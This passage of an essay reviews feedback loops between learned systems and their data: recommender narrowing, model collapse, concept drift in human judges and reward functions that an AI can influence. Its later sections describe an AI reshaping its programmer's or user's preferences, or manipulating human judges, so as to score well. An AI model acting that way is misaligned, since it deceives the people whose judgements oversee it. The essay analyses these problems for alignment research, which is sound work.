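A recommender also gets no data on the films it never showed, since nobody could click on them. Simulations suggest this is a serious problem. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) retrained recommenders on the choices of simulated users who had already been following recommendations. The users' behaviour became more alike, with no gain in how much they liked what they got. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed also lost most of its variety.

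Data from real users show smaller and more mixed effects. *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) followed users of the film site MovieLens and found that recommendations became slightly narrower over time. The narrowing was weaker for people who watched what the site recommended, but they had chosen to do so and may have had broader tastes to begin with.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial, which avoids that problem. Spotify recommended podcasts to some users based on their music history, and to others based on what was popular in their demographic group. Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.9%. It lowered the variety of what each person streamed by 11.5% on average, but raised the variety across all users by 6%. Listeners became less alike even as each one's range narrowed, which is nearly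 the opposite of what Chaney and colleagues' simulation would suggest.

This is good evidence about one turn of the loop, from recommendations to consumption. It doesn't show what would happen after many rounds of retraining on the narrower listening, or whether anyone's taste changed rather than just what they were offered. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a YouTube-like site. They found little change in political opinions, but the exposure was short. In the terms used for the care home, the population of listening records certainly changed. There is much weaker evidence that the labels changed, meaning that the same person would now judge the same item differently.

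### Language models trained on their own text

Language models can produce their own future training examples directly. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was growing by about eight percentage points a year. Developers train language models largely on web text, so new models learn partly from old ones, even if nobody intends it.

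Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested what happens when each generation of a language model is trained on text written by the previous one. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. They repeated the process for nine generations.

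Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Training on the real articles had lowered it from 115 to 34, which means roughly that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely next tokens. In the runs that kept none of the original text, they report that performance worsened by 20 to 28 perplexity points. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about cathedrals, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

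Rare cases disappear first because a finite sample is more likely to miss them. If one sentence in 1,000 is of an unusual kind and each generation learns from 1,000 sentences sampled from the previous one, the chance that a sample contains none of that kind is $(1 - 0.001)^{1000}$, or about 37%. For a kind that makes up one sentence in 100, the chance is about one in 23,000. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its sample can never bring back a kind that has dropped out, so losses accumulate until, in the very long run, only one kind of sentence is left.

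Besides sampling error, another cause is that later models learn errors from earlier ones. In the experiment, this produced sequences that the first model would practically never have written. Many of the outputs were repetitive, so Shumailov and colleagues tried penalising repetition, but perplexity doubled.

Here the population of texts changed when the model's outputs replaced the articles, and the learned distribution changed with it. For a value concept, losing the rare cases is probably worse than it sounds, because people find out what they mean by a word from unusual cases such as Terri Schiavo's. A model could lose all of these cases without much effect on its average score. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) makes the general point that common patterns dominate the usual measures of loss, so those measures can stay steady while variety shrinks.

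### Keeping the original data

Shumailov and colleagues also found that the damage was minor when they mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each generation's training data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a realistic experiment should add each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it, because the data already on the internet remains there after a model is trained.

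They can say exactly how much difference this makes for linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to labels that earlier models produced. Let $d$ be the number of features, $T$ the number of examples added per generation and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the labels. After $n$ generations, the expected test errors are

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

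When each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, the tenth model's squared error is ten times the first model's, and the hundredth model's is a hundred times. When the data accumulates instead, the factors are 1.55 and 1.63, and they never exceed $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. The error stays bounded because generation $i$ contributes only $1/i$ of the data, so its new noise adds only $1/i^2$ as much squared error as the first generation's. Every generation reuses the same features, so only the labels change.

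Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. Test loss rose over the generations when they replaced the data but not when they accumulated them. Their "original" data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests fidelity to a starting dataset more than to human writing. Because accumulation also means training on more data, they ran a version that replaced everything but let the artificial dataset grow to the same size. Loss still rose in that version, but more slowly.

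In their work on images, a model trained on photographs of faces, with all the original photographs kept, went on producing both men and women but stopped producing glasses and other accessories, and its error crept up. Whether this counts as avoiding collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count eight definitions in the literature. Some concern the average error and others the loss of variety or of rare cases, so two groups can disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues expect no runaway growth in average error for models trained on web data, but they do expect some rare cases to be lost and say it is unclear how many or how fast. Given how much text exists, total collapse to a single output would take trillions of generations in the simple sampling model above, but the same model starts dropping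 rare kinds in the first generation.

Later results have mostly identified the conditions under which the reply to Shumailov and colleagues holds. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, study maximum likelihood, the standard method for choosing the model that makes the observed data most probable. They prove that accumulation keeps every model close to the truth, even as the real share of the data shrinks toward zero, if the models vary smoothly with their parameters and each generation is large enough. The required size grows only slowly with the number of generations. Without the smoothness conditions, they construct cases where the first model is excellent and the second is likely to be bad, even though all the real data is still in the training set. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) looks for the exact conditions for avoiding collapse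 when the data is bell-shaped. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that, in a model of categorical data, estimates can only get worse unless fresh information arrives from the real distribution. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, where the error also grows with each generation, but by less and less.

The most pessimistic result comes from *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which proves for regression that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The synthetic data carry labels from a wrong rule, and with plenty of data they add an error of about $p^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta$, where $p$ is the synthetic share and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta$ measures how wrong the rule is. At 1%, $p^2$ is 0.0001, so the added error may be too small to notice, although more data will never remove it. At 24%, $p^2$ is nearly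 0.06, and the error is harder to ignore if the labels are badly wrong.

All these multi-generation experiments used small models. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) came closest to industrial practice but tested only one generation. Mixing in rephrased web text did no visible harm at the scales it tested, but mixing in textbook-style text written from scratch by a model raised the loss on other kinds of text, especially with small datasets. Developers also filter the text they collect, and Visokay and colleagues' figures suggest this could help. AI text was present on 11.6% of pages from the web's most heavily linked sites, compared with 27.5% of pages from the least linked sites.

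### When somebody selects the outputs

In the loops described so far, the models' outputs went into the next training set unselected. In practice, people publish the outputs they like, and developers keep the ones that a reward model or filter scores highly. Selection is supposed to protect against collapse, and it can when outputs are judged against the true distribution. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, study selection that instead favours outputs close to some target.

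In this setting, the data has a bell-shaped distribution, and each generation's examples are added to all the earlier ones. Without selection, if each generation adds 100 examples, the expected variance settles at about 98% of its original value. With selection toward a target, the average moves to the target and the variance goes to zero, even though the original data is kept.

For example, suppose the target is the average and each generation keeps the half of its outputs closest to it. That half has only about 14% of the variance of the full set. Ignoring sampling error, the variance of the accumulated data falls to 57% of the original after one generation, 14% after ten and 2% after a hundred. The original examples all remain, but after a hundred generations they make up one part in 101 of the data, and the examples added since vary less.

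Qiao and colleagues mainly study hospitals and banks that can check synthetic data only against their own unrepresentative records. In their experiments, pooling information from several such institutions without sharing the raw data reduced the loss of variety. They note that the mathematics also covers deliberate selection, such as generating many answers and keeping the one people would prefer. This result is the most relevant to an optimizer. Keeping old examples dilutes random error, which points in a different direction each time, but it does much less against a steady push in one direction, because the new examples all shift the same way and eventually outnumber the old ones.

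A developer could prevent the dilution by fixing the original data's share of every training set. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) studies training with such quotas of fresh real data. It uses measurements on a single generation to estimate the chance that rare kinds of output will vanish despite the quota. This estimate would be a more useful warning than average loss, which changes late, if at all.

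### People who write like language models

Fresh data help only if they're independent of the models, and people now use the models to write. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites estimates that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 went through a language model, and that models had modified about 22% of computer science papers by September of that year. The estimates rest on sudden rises in words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve". According to the review, this overuse probably comes from training on human preferences, so a reward model's quirks end up in scientific prose.

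This evidence shows only that writing changed, and people may still talk as they did before. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) looked for the same words in unscripted speech, where nobody is pasting from a chatbot. It found a moderate increase for some of the words, much smaller than the increase in writing. The study can't attribute the increase to AI, because some of the words may already have been spreading and it had no comparison group of English speakers without chatbots.

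The evidence that models change a text's meaning is stronger. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each came with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. The study gave the original essays and comments to three commercial models and compared their revisions with the students'. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models' were large and went in the same direction, into a region of the researchers' map of meanings that no human essay had occupied. This happened even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that America was not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. A model asked for a grammar edit kept the conclusion but reversed the reason, writing that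 the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

In a second study, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. Heavy users produced nearly 70% more essays that took no side. But people chose how much to use the chatbot, and those with no firm opinion may have used it most, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of revisions.

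They also examined the 21% of peer reviews at a large 2026 machine-learning conference that a separate analysis had identified as AI-generated or heavily AI-edited. These reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance. Reviewers didn't choose at random whether to use AI, so some of the gap may come from differences in the reviewers or the papers they reviewed. But a system that used such reviews as labels for "good research" would be learning partly from the judgements of earlier models, under the names of human experts.

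Developers already have an archive of text from before 2022, which is safe from the influence of models, but it contains no judgements about cases that arose later. For those cases, developers need current human judgements, and a record that a person supplied a judgement no longer shows that it was independent of a model.

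## Human standards that shift with the cases people see

A developer could collect judgements from people who work without a chatbot, but the system can still influence those judgements by changing the other cases these people see. If the care home's assistant cures most of the residents, the doctor whose examinations served as the anchor will see mostly healthy people, and may start to judge a resident with a slight cough as unwell.

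### Blue dots and unethical proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people keep a concept fixed when its instances become rare. In the first study, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and pressed a key to show whether each was blue. The shades ran from very purple to very blue. For some students, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the others, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then 40%, 28% and 16% over the next three blocks of 50, and 6% for the rest. The students were not told whether their answers were right.

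Students who saw a steady mix of dots judged each shade the same way at the end as at the beginning. Those who saw blue dots become rare began to call some dots "blue" that they would earlier have called "not blue". Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change.

The effect persisted when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, and when the drop was sudden. In another study, they asked some students to judge each shade the same way throughout, and offered some of those students $10 if they were among the five most consistent. On the paper's main statistical measure, the shift was 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with the instruction and the money. The instruction and money together reduced the effect by about 30%, while the instruction alone didn't reduce it. When blue dots became more common instead, the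 concept of blue shrank.

The same thing happened with more complex concepts. In a study of 48 people, one group of about 24 students saw threatening faces become rare, and they began to see threats in faces they would earlier have judged harmless. In the last study, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. When the share of clearly unethical proposals dropped from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when the plant causes itching.

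These were small groups of students at one university, and attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. Mühlbauer's *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two successful replications with colours. In March 2026, a researcher wrote on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page that proposes replications, that a student's online attempt to reproduce the first study had failed. Clearer Thinking repeated a related experiment in which women had become more likely to call other bodies overweight as they saw more thin ones. It found no significant effect among 201 women, but attributed this to a design that rarely showed the ambiguous bodies whose classification was most likely to change. The basic effect with colours is probably real, but its size outside the laboratory is unknown.

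### Why rarity might change a judgement

One explanation is that people judge a case by its position among the cases they have seen. In range–frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, a judgement $J$ of a case $x$ mixes two kinds of position:

$$J(x) = w\,R(x) + (1-w)\,F(x)$$

$R(x)$ is how far $x$ lies along the range from the lowest case to the highest, $F(x)$ is the share of cases below it, and $w$ is the weight on $R$. Suppose $R$ and $F$ count equally, and a person calls a dot blue when $J$ exceeds one half. Shades run from 0 (purple) to 100 (blue), with dots spread evenly within each half of the scale. If each half supplies the same number of dots, the boundary is at 50. If only 6% of dots come from the blue half, a dot at 45 has more than 84% of the others below it, so its $J$ rises from 0.45 to about 0.65 and the person calls it blue. The boundary moves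 to about 35.

The theory also predicts that adding more extreme blues would stretch the range and make an ambiguous dot seem less blue again. Albrecht and Spektor report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that Levari tried this in 2022 and that it reduced or eliminated the effect.

Robert Wilson proposed a different model in 2018, which Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, applied to new data. It predicts the chance of answering "blue" on trial $t$ as

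$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_f f_t + \beta_F F_t + \beta_C C_t)}}$$

$f_t$ is the present dot, $F_t$ is a running total of past dots and $C_t$ is a running total of past answers, with recent trials counting more in both totals. The $\beta$s are weights the researchers estimate from each person's answers. A run of purple dots pushes the next answer towards "blue", but a run of "not blue" answers pushes it towards another "not blue". The concept expands when the push from the dots is stronger. Devine and colleagues found that 60 adults aged 60 or over shifted less than 60 younger adults when judging both dots and ethics. In the model, part of the difference comes from the older adults' tendency to repeat their previous answers.

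These models don't show whether the dots look different or people just answer differently. Mühlbauer asked people how similar colours were, without naming any category, and found that perceived similarity also depended on the mix. This suggests that the change is at least partly in perception, so telling people to apply the same rule might not prevent it.

### When judges learn whether they were right

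Airport screeners and radiologists usually make the opposite error, missing more targets when targets are rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback accounts for much of the difference. Participants judged dots while the share of blue ones fell from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, they called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in earlier work. When they were told after each answer whether it was right, with the middle of the color range as the boundary, they called fewer dots blue.

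Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they are answering "no" and compensate. This conflicts with Wilson's model, in which giving an answer makes people more likely to give it again. Lyu and colleagues explain the feedback result more convincingly, as an attempt to balance misses and false alarms. If a judge gets a fifth of targets and a fifth of non-targets wrong, 100 cases with 50 targets produce 10 misses and 10 false alarms. With 10 targets, there are 2 misses and 18 false alarms, so a judge who wants to balance the two errors will say "yes" less often.

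The shift seems weaker in medical tasks. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) tested how 21 medical professionals and 25 novices identified abnormal blood cells as these became rarer. Both groups became stricter with feedback, the professionals less so, and neither changed significantly without it. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found only a weak and statistically insignificant expansion without feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe think expansion may be most reliable where there is no clear standard to consult, as with "blue" or "unethical", though they say nobody has tested this systematically. If they are right, value concepts are among the most likely to expand.

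Feedback is also hardest to supply for such concepts. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people who check identity documents, points out that if the true answer were available, nobody would need the human screener. Lyu and colleagues propose mixing a few cases with known answers into an expert's work, but don't know how effective occasional feedback would be. A biopsy can provide the known answer for a tumour, but the answer for an unethical proposal has to come from somebody's earlier judgement, so feedback would enforce that person's standard whether or not it was good.

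A developer who replaced human judges with a model would change the direction of the error, but the standard would still shift, because models' judgments also depend on the mix of cases they see. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. The network then erred in the opposite direction from Levari's students, recognising only 61% of the rare category's cases while applying the label to almost nothing else. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports that a language model, LLaMA-3, became more likely to label sentences harmful as the share of harmful sentences in its prompt rose.

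### Retraining on judgements that have moved

In a hypothetical example, a filter learns from human judges which messages to block as harmful. Each round brings 1,000 messages, spread evenly in severity from 0 to 100. At first, the judges see every message and call those above 50 harmful. The filter learns this boundary and blocks 90% of the messages above it. From then on, the judges see only the messages that get through, receive no feedback, and follow the range–frequency formula with equal weights for range and frequency. The filter retrains on their new labels after each round.

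| Filter's boundary | Messages blocked | Share of visible messages that judges then call harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 35% |
| 35 | 581 | 30% |
| 30 | 634 | 27% |
| 24 (where it settles) | 684 | 24% |

After the first round, only 50 of the 550 visible messages, or 9%, are harmful by the original standard. The judges report 35%, so the filter looks much less successful than it is, and the developer has a reason to make it stricter. The final filter blocks 234 messages per round that the original judges would have called harmless and still lets through 50 that they would have called harmful. Retraining produces the same filter again, so it is performatively stable.

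The numbers depend on the assumptions, especially that judges see only filtered messages and that their standards stay shifted between sessions. Albrecht and Spektor note that nobody knows whether the change lasts or depends on what people have just seen. But the direction of the loop follows from the effect itself, because as harm gets rarer, the judges' concept of it broadens, the retrained filter blocks more, and harm gets rarer still. If judges instead applied the label less readily as harm got rarer, as people given feedback do, the loop would partly correct itself. The retrained filter would block less, harm would become more common, and the judges would apply the label more readily again.

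The developer of this filter could keep the mix of messages the judges see constant by giving them a random sample taken before filtering, and their boundary would stay at 50. This works because the harmful messages still arrive. If a system prevents a harm altogether, its developer has no new cases to sample and has to use old ones.

A system that earns its reward when judges report little harm could also exploit the effect by showing them more severe cases, so that they report fewer of the moderate ones. *Visual body size norms and the under‐detection of overweight and obesity* shows how this can happen with a concept that has a medical definition. Participants all judged the same overweight woman. Of those who had first looked at women with obesity, 43% underestimated her weight status, compared with 13% of those who had looked at women of normal weight.

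### People who react to being classified

Unlike a dot that someone calls blue, a person may change in response to a diagnosis. In Ian Hacking's looping effect, people learn how experts have classified them and behave differently, and the experts then revise the classification to fit the new behaviour. In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), Hacking called kinds that work this way interactive, and contrasted them with indifferent kinds such as quarks, whose behaviour doesn't depend on what physicists call them.

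Hacking's best-known case is multiple personality, which he described at length in *Rewriting the Soul* (1995) and again in a 2006 essay, *Making Up People*. Around 1970, after decades in which doctors rarely diagnosed it, a few psychiatrists began to report striking new cases. Books and television made the condition famous, and more unhappy people came to clinics with its symptoms. The early patients had two or three personalities. Within about a decade, by Hacking's account, the average was 17. Doctors came to expect the larger numbers, and therapists encouraged patients to reveal more personalities. Doctors also came to believe that childhood abuse was the cause, and patients then recovered memories of abuse. In 1994 American psychiatrists redefined the condition by renaming it dissociative identity disorder.

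Hacking thought being a "multiple" had become a way to live and to understand one's own unhappiness, which it had not been in 1955. He didn't claim the patients were pretending. Clinicians who defended the diagnosis replied that the condition had always existed and that doctors had finally learned to recognise it.

Rachel Cooper objected in *Why Hacking Is Wrong about Human Kinds* (2004) that such feedback does not show that kinds of people differ fundamentally from natural kinds. Other natural kinds also change in response to what people do. For example, bacteria evolve resistance when doctors classify them as dangerous and attack them with antibiotics. Hacking's answer is that bacteria, unlike patients diagnosed with multiple personality, do not respond to the idea of being classified that way. Cooper accepts that the mechanisms differ but doubts that this affects whether something is a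 natural kind.

Muhammad Ali Khalidi argued in *Interactive Kinds* (2010) that interactive kinds are not confined to human beings. Breeders breed from the dogs that fit their idea of a good dog. This changes dogs, even though the dogs don't understand what is happening, and later breeders form their ideas from the changed dogs.

Khalidi's broader definition is more useful for a system that learns a concept and acts on it, because the definition also covers cases such as Armstrong's panguens. But awareness still matters, because people who know about a label can resist it, exaggerate the behaviour that got them labelled, or take the label over and redefine it, as gay people did with a category that doctors had treated as an illness. Strategic classification leaves out people who come to see themselves differently because of a decision.

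### Concept creep

Concepts can also expand across a whole society. Levari and colleagues mention that a 1960 dictionary defined "aggression" as an unprovoked attack or invasion, while some people now use the word for failing to make enough eye contact. The psychologist Nick Haslam named this pattern in *Concept Creep* (2016), where he traced the concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice through the psychological literature.

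Haslam distinguished vertical creep, in which a concept extends to milder cases, from horizontal creep, in which it extends to new kinds of cases. Early researchers on bullying used the word only when children deliberately and repeatedly picked on someone weaker. Later writers relaxed the requirements of repetition and intent (vertical creep) and applied the word to adults at work and to messages online (horizontal creep).

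Prevalence-induced concept change could explain some vertical creep, if severe cases have become rarer. It explains horizontal creep much less well, since online bullying is a new type of case, not an existing one that sat just outside the boundary. An hour of looking at dots is also very different from decades of argument among researchers, campaigners and lawyers. Levari and colleagues offer the effect as a possible cause and take no position on whether the expansions are good.

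In replies published with Haslam's article, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt linked the expansion to the politics of academic psychologists, while Mina Cikara argued that broader concepts can give people with little power a way to name what others do to them. Haslam thought that a broader concept of harm can draw attention to suffering that people used to ignore, but that it can also lead people to treat ordinary unhappiness as illness and to see themselves as victims.

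Whether such a shift is an error depends on the concept. For centuries English law did not count a husband's forced sex with his wife as rape, and the courts abandoned that exception in 1991. Few people would now call that expansion of the concept an error, and the judges could see the problem without rape first becoming rare. In contrast, Levari's students had no reason to reject a proposal at the end of the session that they would have approved at the start. Some concepts should depend on the available cases. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper who accepts speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run short, and contrast it with a police officer who begins to count jaywalking as assault. The officer may well have more time for jaywalkers once assaults are rare, but that is a reason to change priorities, not the meaning of "assault".

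### Finding out what changed

Suppose the care home's doctor calls residents "unwell" more often this year than last. The doctor's perception may have shifted because the cases they compare residents with have changed. The residents themselves may have changed, perhaps because they now know that the home is watching for illness. Or the doctor may have learned that a symptom everyone used to dismiss is serious. If the home kept good records of last year's residents, it could test these explanations.

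| Test | Perception shifted | Residents changed | Understanding improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor judges old records among this year's cases | New verdict | Old verdict | New verdict |
| Doctor judges old records among last year's mix | Old verdict | Old verdict | New verdict |
| Outside doctor compares matching old and new cases | No difference | A difference | No difference until told the reason |

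The old records have to be hidden among the others, or the doctor may remember them and try to be consistent. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, used hidden repeats with two annotators who marked passages as annoying or not. One gave 61 of 80 repeated passages the same label as before, and the other gave 67. The few changes into and out of "annoying" showed no clear drift, but one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labeled on different days. Eighty repeats were probably too few to show whether the standard had moved or the second batch was more annoying.

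Judges can also get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) found that, of 2,571 crowd workers labelling pictures, 18 became less accurate by more than ten percentage points in the second half of a session. Cases with obvious answers help to identify tiredness, because an inattentive judge may get them wrong, while one whose standard has shifted will still get them right.

Restoring the old mix may take time to work. In a version of their experiment with shapes, Lyu and colleagues found that people who had become stricter while receiving feedback stayed strict after the feedback stopped and the mix returned to half and half. A verdict that stays the same through the first few cases of the old mix is therefore weak evidence of better understanding. Stronger evidence would be a reason that the doctor can state, that outside doctors check and accept, and that predicts something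 measurable, such as which residents later fall ill. Moral concepts have no such outcome to measure, but people can still check whether a reason relies on a false belief and whether those who accept it apply it even when it is inconvenient.

Old records are less useful when the new standard depends on something nobody recorded. Defenders of multiple personality could say that psychiatrists in 1955 never asked about other personalities, so their absence from the notes proves little. The explanations can also be true at the same time. In the case Hacking studied, doctors' expectations and patients' behaviour both changed, and each change helped cause the other.

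An optimizer makes the tests harder to interpret if it can talk to the judges. It could give them a persuasive but bad reason to change their verdict, and they would then keep the new verdict when shown the old mix of cases again, just as they would after a real improvement. A comparison group that the system has never influenced could help expose this, particularly if its members hear the reason together with the best objections to it. The developer would have to set that group aside before deployment, because a widely used system may soon influence nearly everyone.

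## Judging by people's first, current or final standards

A system that can change people's standards can also change the scores they give it. Its developers therefore have to decide whether to judge it by the standards people held when they first encountered it, the ones they hold now, or the ones they end up with.

### A machine that does what its programmer wants

In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose rule is "Do what I want". Suppose its designers get close enough to this that the AI values outcomes as follows:

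| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer weakly wants X | +20 | 0 |
| Programmer strongly wants Y | 0 | +60 |

The programmer starts with a weak wish for X, which is hard to get. The AI does best by making the programmer crave Y and then producing a lot of Y. Y might be iron atoms, which are very stable.

Yudkowsky rejects the obvious fixes. If the designers cap the score, or tell the AI to ignore how strongly the programmer wants things, the AI still does better by making the programmer want something it can supply with near certainty. If they forbid it to change the programmer at all, it can't talk to the programmer, because conversation changes people. If they forbid only particular methods, it has a reason to look for others.

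*Morality as Fixed Computation* compares two calculators. One works out 2 + 3, so only 5 is correct. The other works out what it will display when someone presses those keys, so whatever it displays is correct. "Do what I want" resembles the second calculator, since the AI can give the programmer a new wish and then meet the standard by fulfilling it. Yudkowsky argues that people are more like the first, because they don't welcome the prospect of acquiring a strong desire for something easy to provide. In the comments, one reader objects that ascetics do train themselves to want less. Another replies that ascetics change only their means and keep their deeper aims.

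The best argument for freezing the standard at the start follows from the calculator example. Developers who let the standard change need some way to judge each change. If they use the new standard, every successful change will pass, including one the system made for its own convenience. If they use the old standard, they have in effect kept it. Freezing the standard doesn't have to freeze people's opinions. Yudkowsky wants to hold fixed the question people are asking, which is roughly how to protect each other from harm and have more fun and more control over their lives. Moral arguments can still change people's answers, and even what they count as a moral argument.

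Nobody can write this question down, as Yudkowsky admits. Developers can freeze only a reward model learned from judgements that people made by a certain date, and those judgements are answers to the question, not the question itself. The commenter Tom McCabe asks what an AI should do if someone reprogrammed all of humanity to like murder. Another commenter replies that the AI would decide by the old morality. That seems right for murder, but it would be wrong for slavery if the developers had recorded their standard from slaveholders in 1800. The argument for freezing a standard is therefore strongest when the system itself causes the change in people's judgements.

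### Making the standard part of the changing world

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn the problem into mathematics. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. Their dynamic-reward version adds a set $\Theta$ of standards that a person might hold. Each standard $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$ and stands for everything that affects how the person scores events, including beliefs and moods. The transition rule is

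$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

so an action $a_t$ can change the person as well as the state of the world, $s_t$. The same step can now have several scores, one for each standard, and the agent has no total to maximise until someone decides which standard scores which step. The decision makes no difference if one policy is best by every standard the person could come to hold. Carroll and colleagues call all other cases normatively ambiguous.

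In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his ordinary self. Each version of Bob scores the AI's actions as follows, whatever state he would be in at the time:

| | Show conspiracies | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracist Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts as his ordinary self, and the AI maximises the sum of the scores he would give at each moment. Over $H$ steps, doing nothing earns $10H$. Showing conspiracies loses 100 on the first step but earns 100 on each later one, from a Bob who now likes them:

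$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$$

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and converting Bob scores 0. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30 and converting him scores 100, and over ten steps the scores are 100 and 800. Every score is the one Bob would give at the time, so the AI has not misread him at any point.

Carroll and colleagues argue that calling conspiracist Bob better off because he really values each step at 100 assumes that 100 from one self means as much as 100 from another. If ordinary Bob knew how the AI added up the scores, he could protect himself by scoring conspiracies at −10,000. Conspiracist Bob could then raise his own scores, and so on without end.

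### Keeping the first standard

If the AI instead scores every step by ordinary Bob's standard, it leaves him alone, as freezing is meant to ensure. But if Bob was already a conspiracist when the developers recorded his standard, the AI shows him conspiracies at every step under the same rule. If he later loses interest by chance and wants the AI to stop, stopping still scores −100 by the recorded standard and continuing scores 100, so the AI converts him back.

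This is lock-in, where an early standard becomes entrenched and later, legitimate changes of mind have no effect. Recording Bob's standard again every month might not help, because he will keep asking for conspiracies as long as the AI keeps him a conspiracist.

Scoring by people's first standard can also lead an optimizer to change them so that they no longer hold it. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. By his first standard, the assistant should still make him a poet and keep him one. The same would be true if he scored each step at −1,000, because his later scores aren't counted.

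A frozen standard may also fail to cover situations that the system creates. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed encoding of values will fit such situations poorly. For example, the difference between human and AI writing became an ethical question once millions of people wrote with AI, and judgements recorded earlier don't settle it, just as ancient examples did not settle the Schiavo case. The paper adds that new preference data cannot solve this problem because people would express their preferences in the old concepts. That seems too strong, since people also invent new concepts for new situations. But a developer who wants to use those new concepts has to unfreeze the standard.

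### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. For each objective, the table gives the policy that is best over a long run when Bob starts as his ordinary self, and the one that is best when Derek starts out wanting to be a poet.

| Objective | Standard that scores each step | Convert Bob? | Make Derek a poet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one the person holds at that step | Yes | No |
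| Final reward | The one the person holds at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Initial reward | The one the person held at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have held at that step without the AI | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current one, but the AI may not alter how standards develop | No | No |
| Myopic reward | The current one, looking only one step ahead | No | Yes |
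| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each with a veto | No | No |

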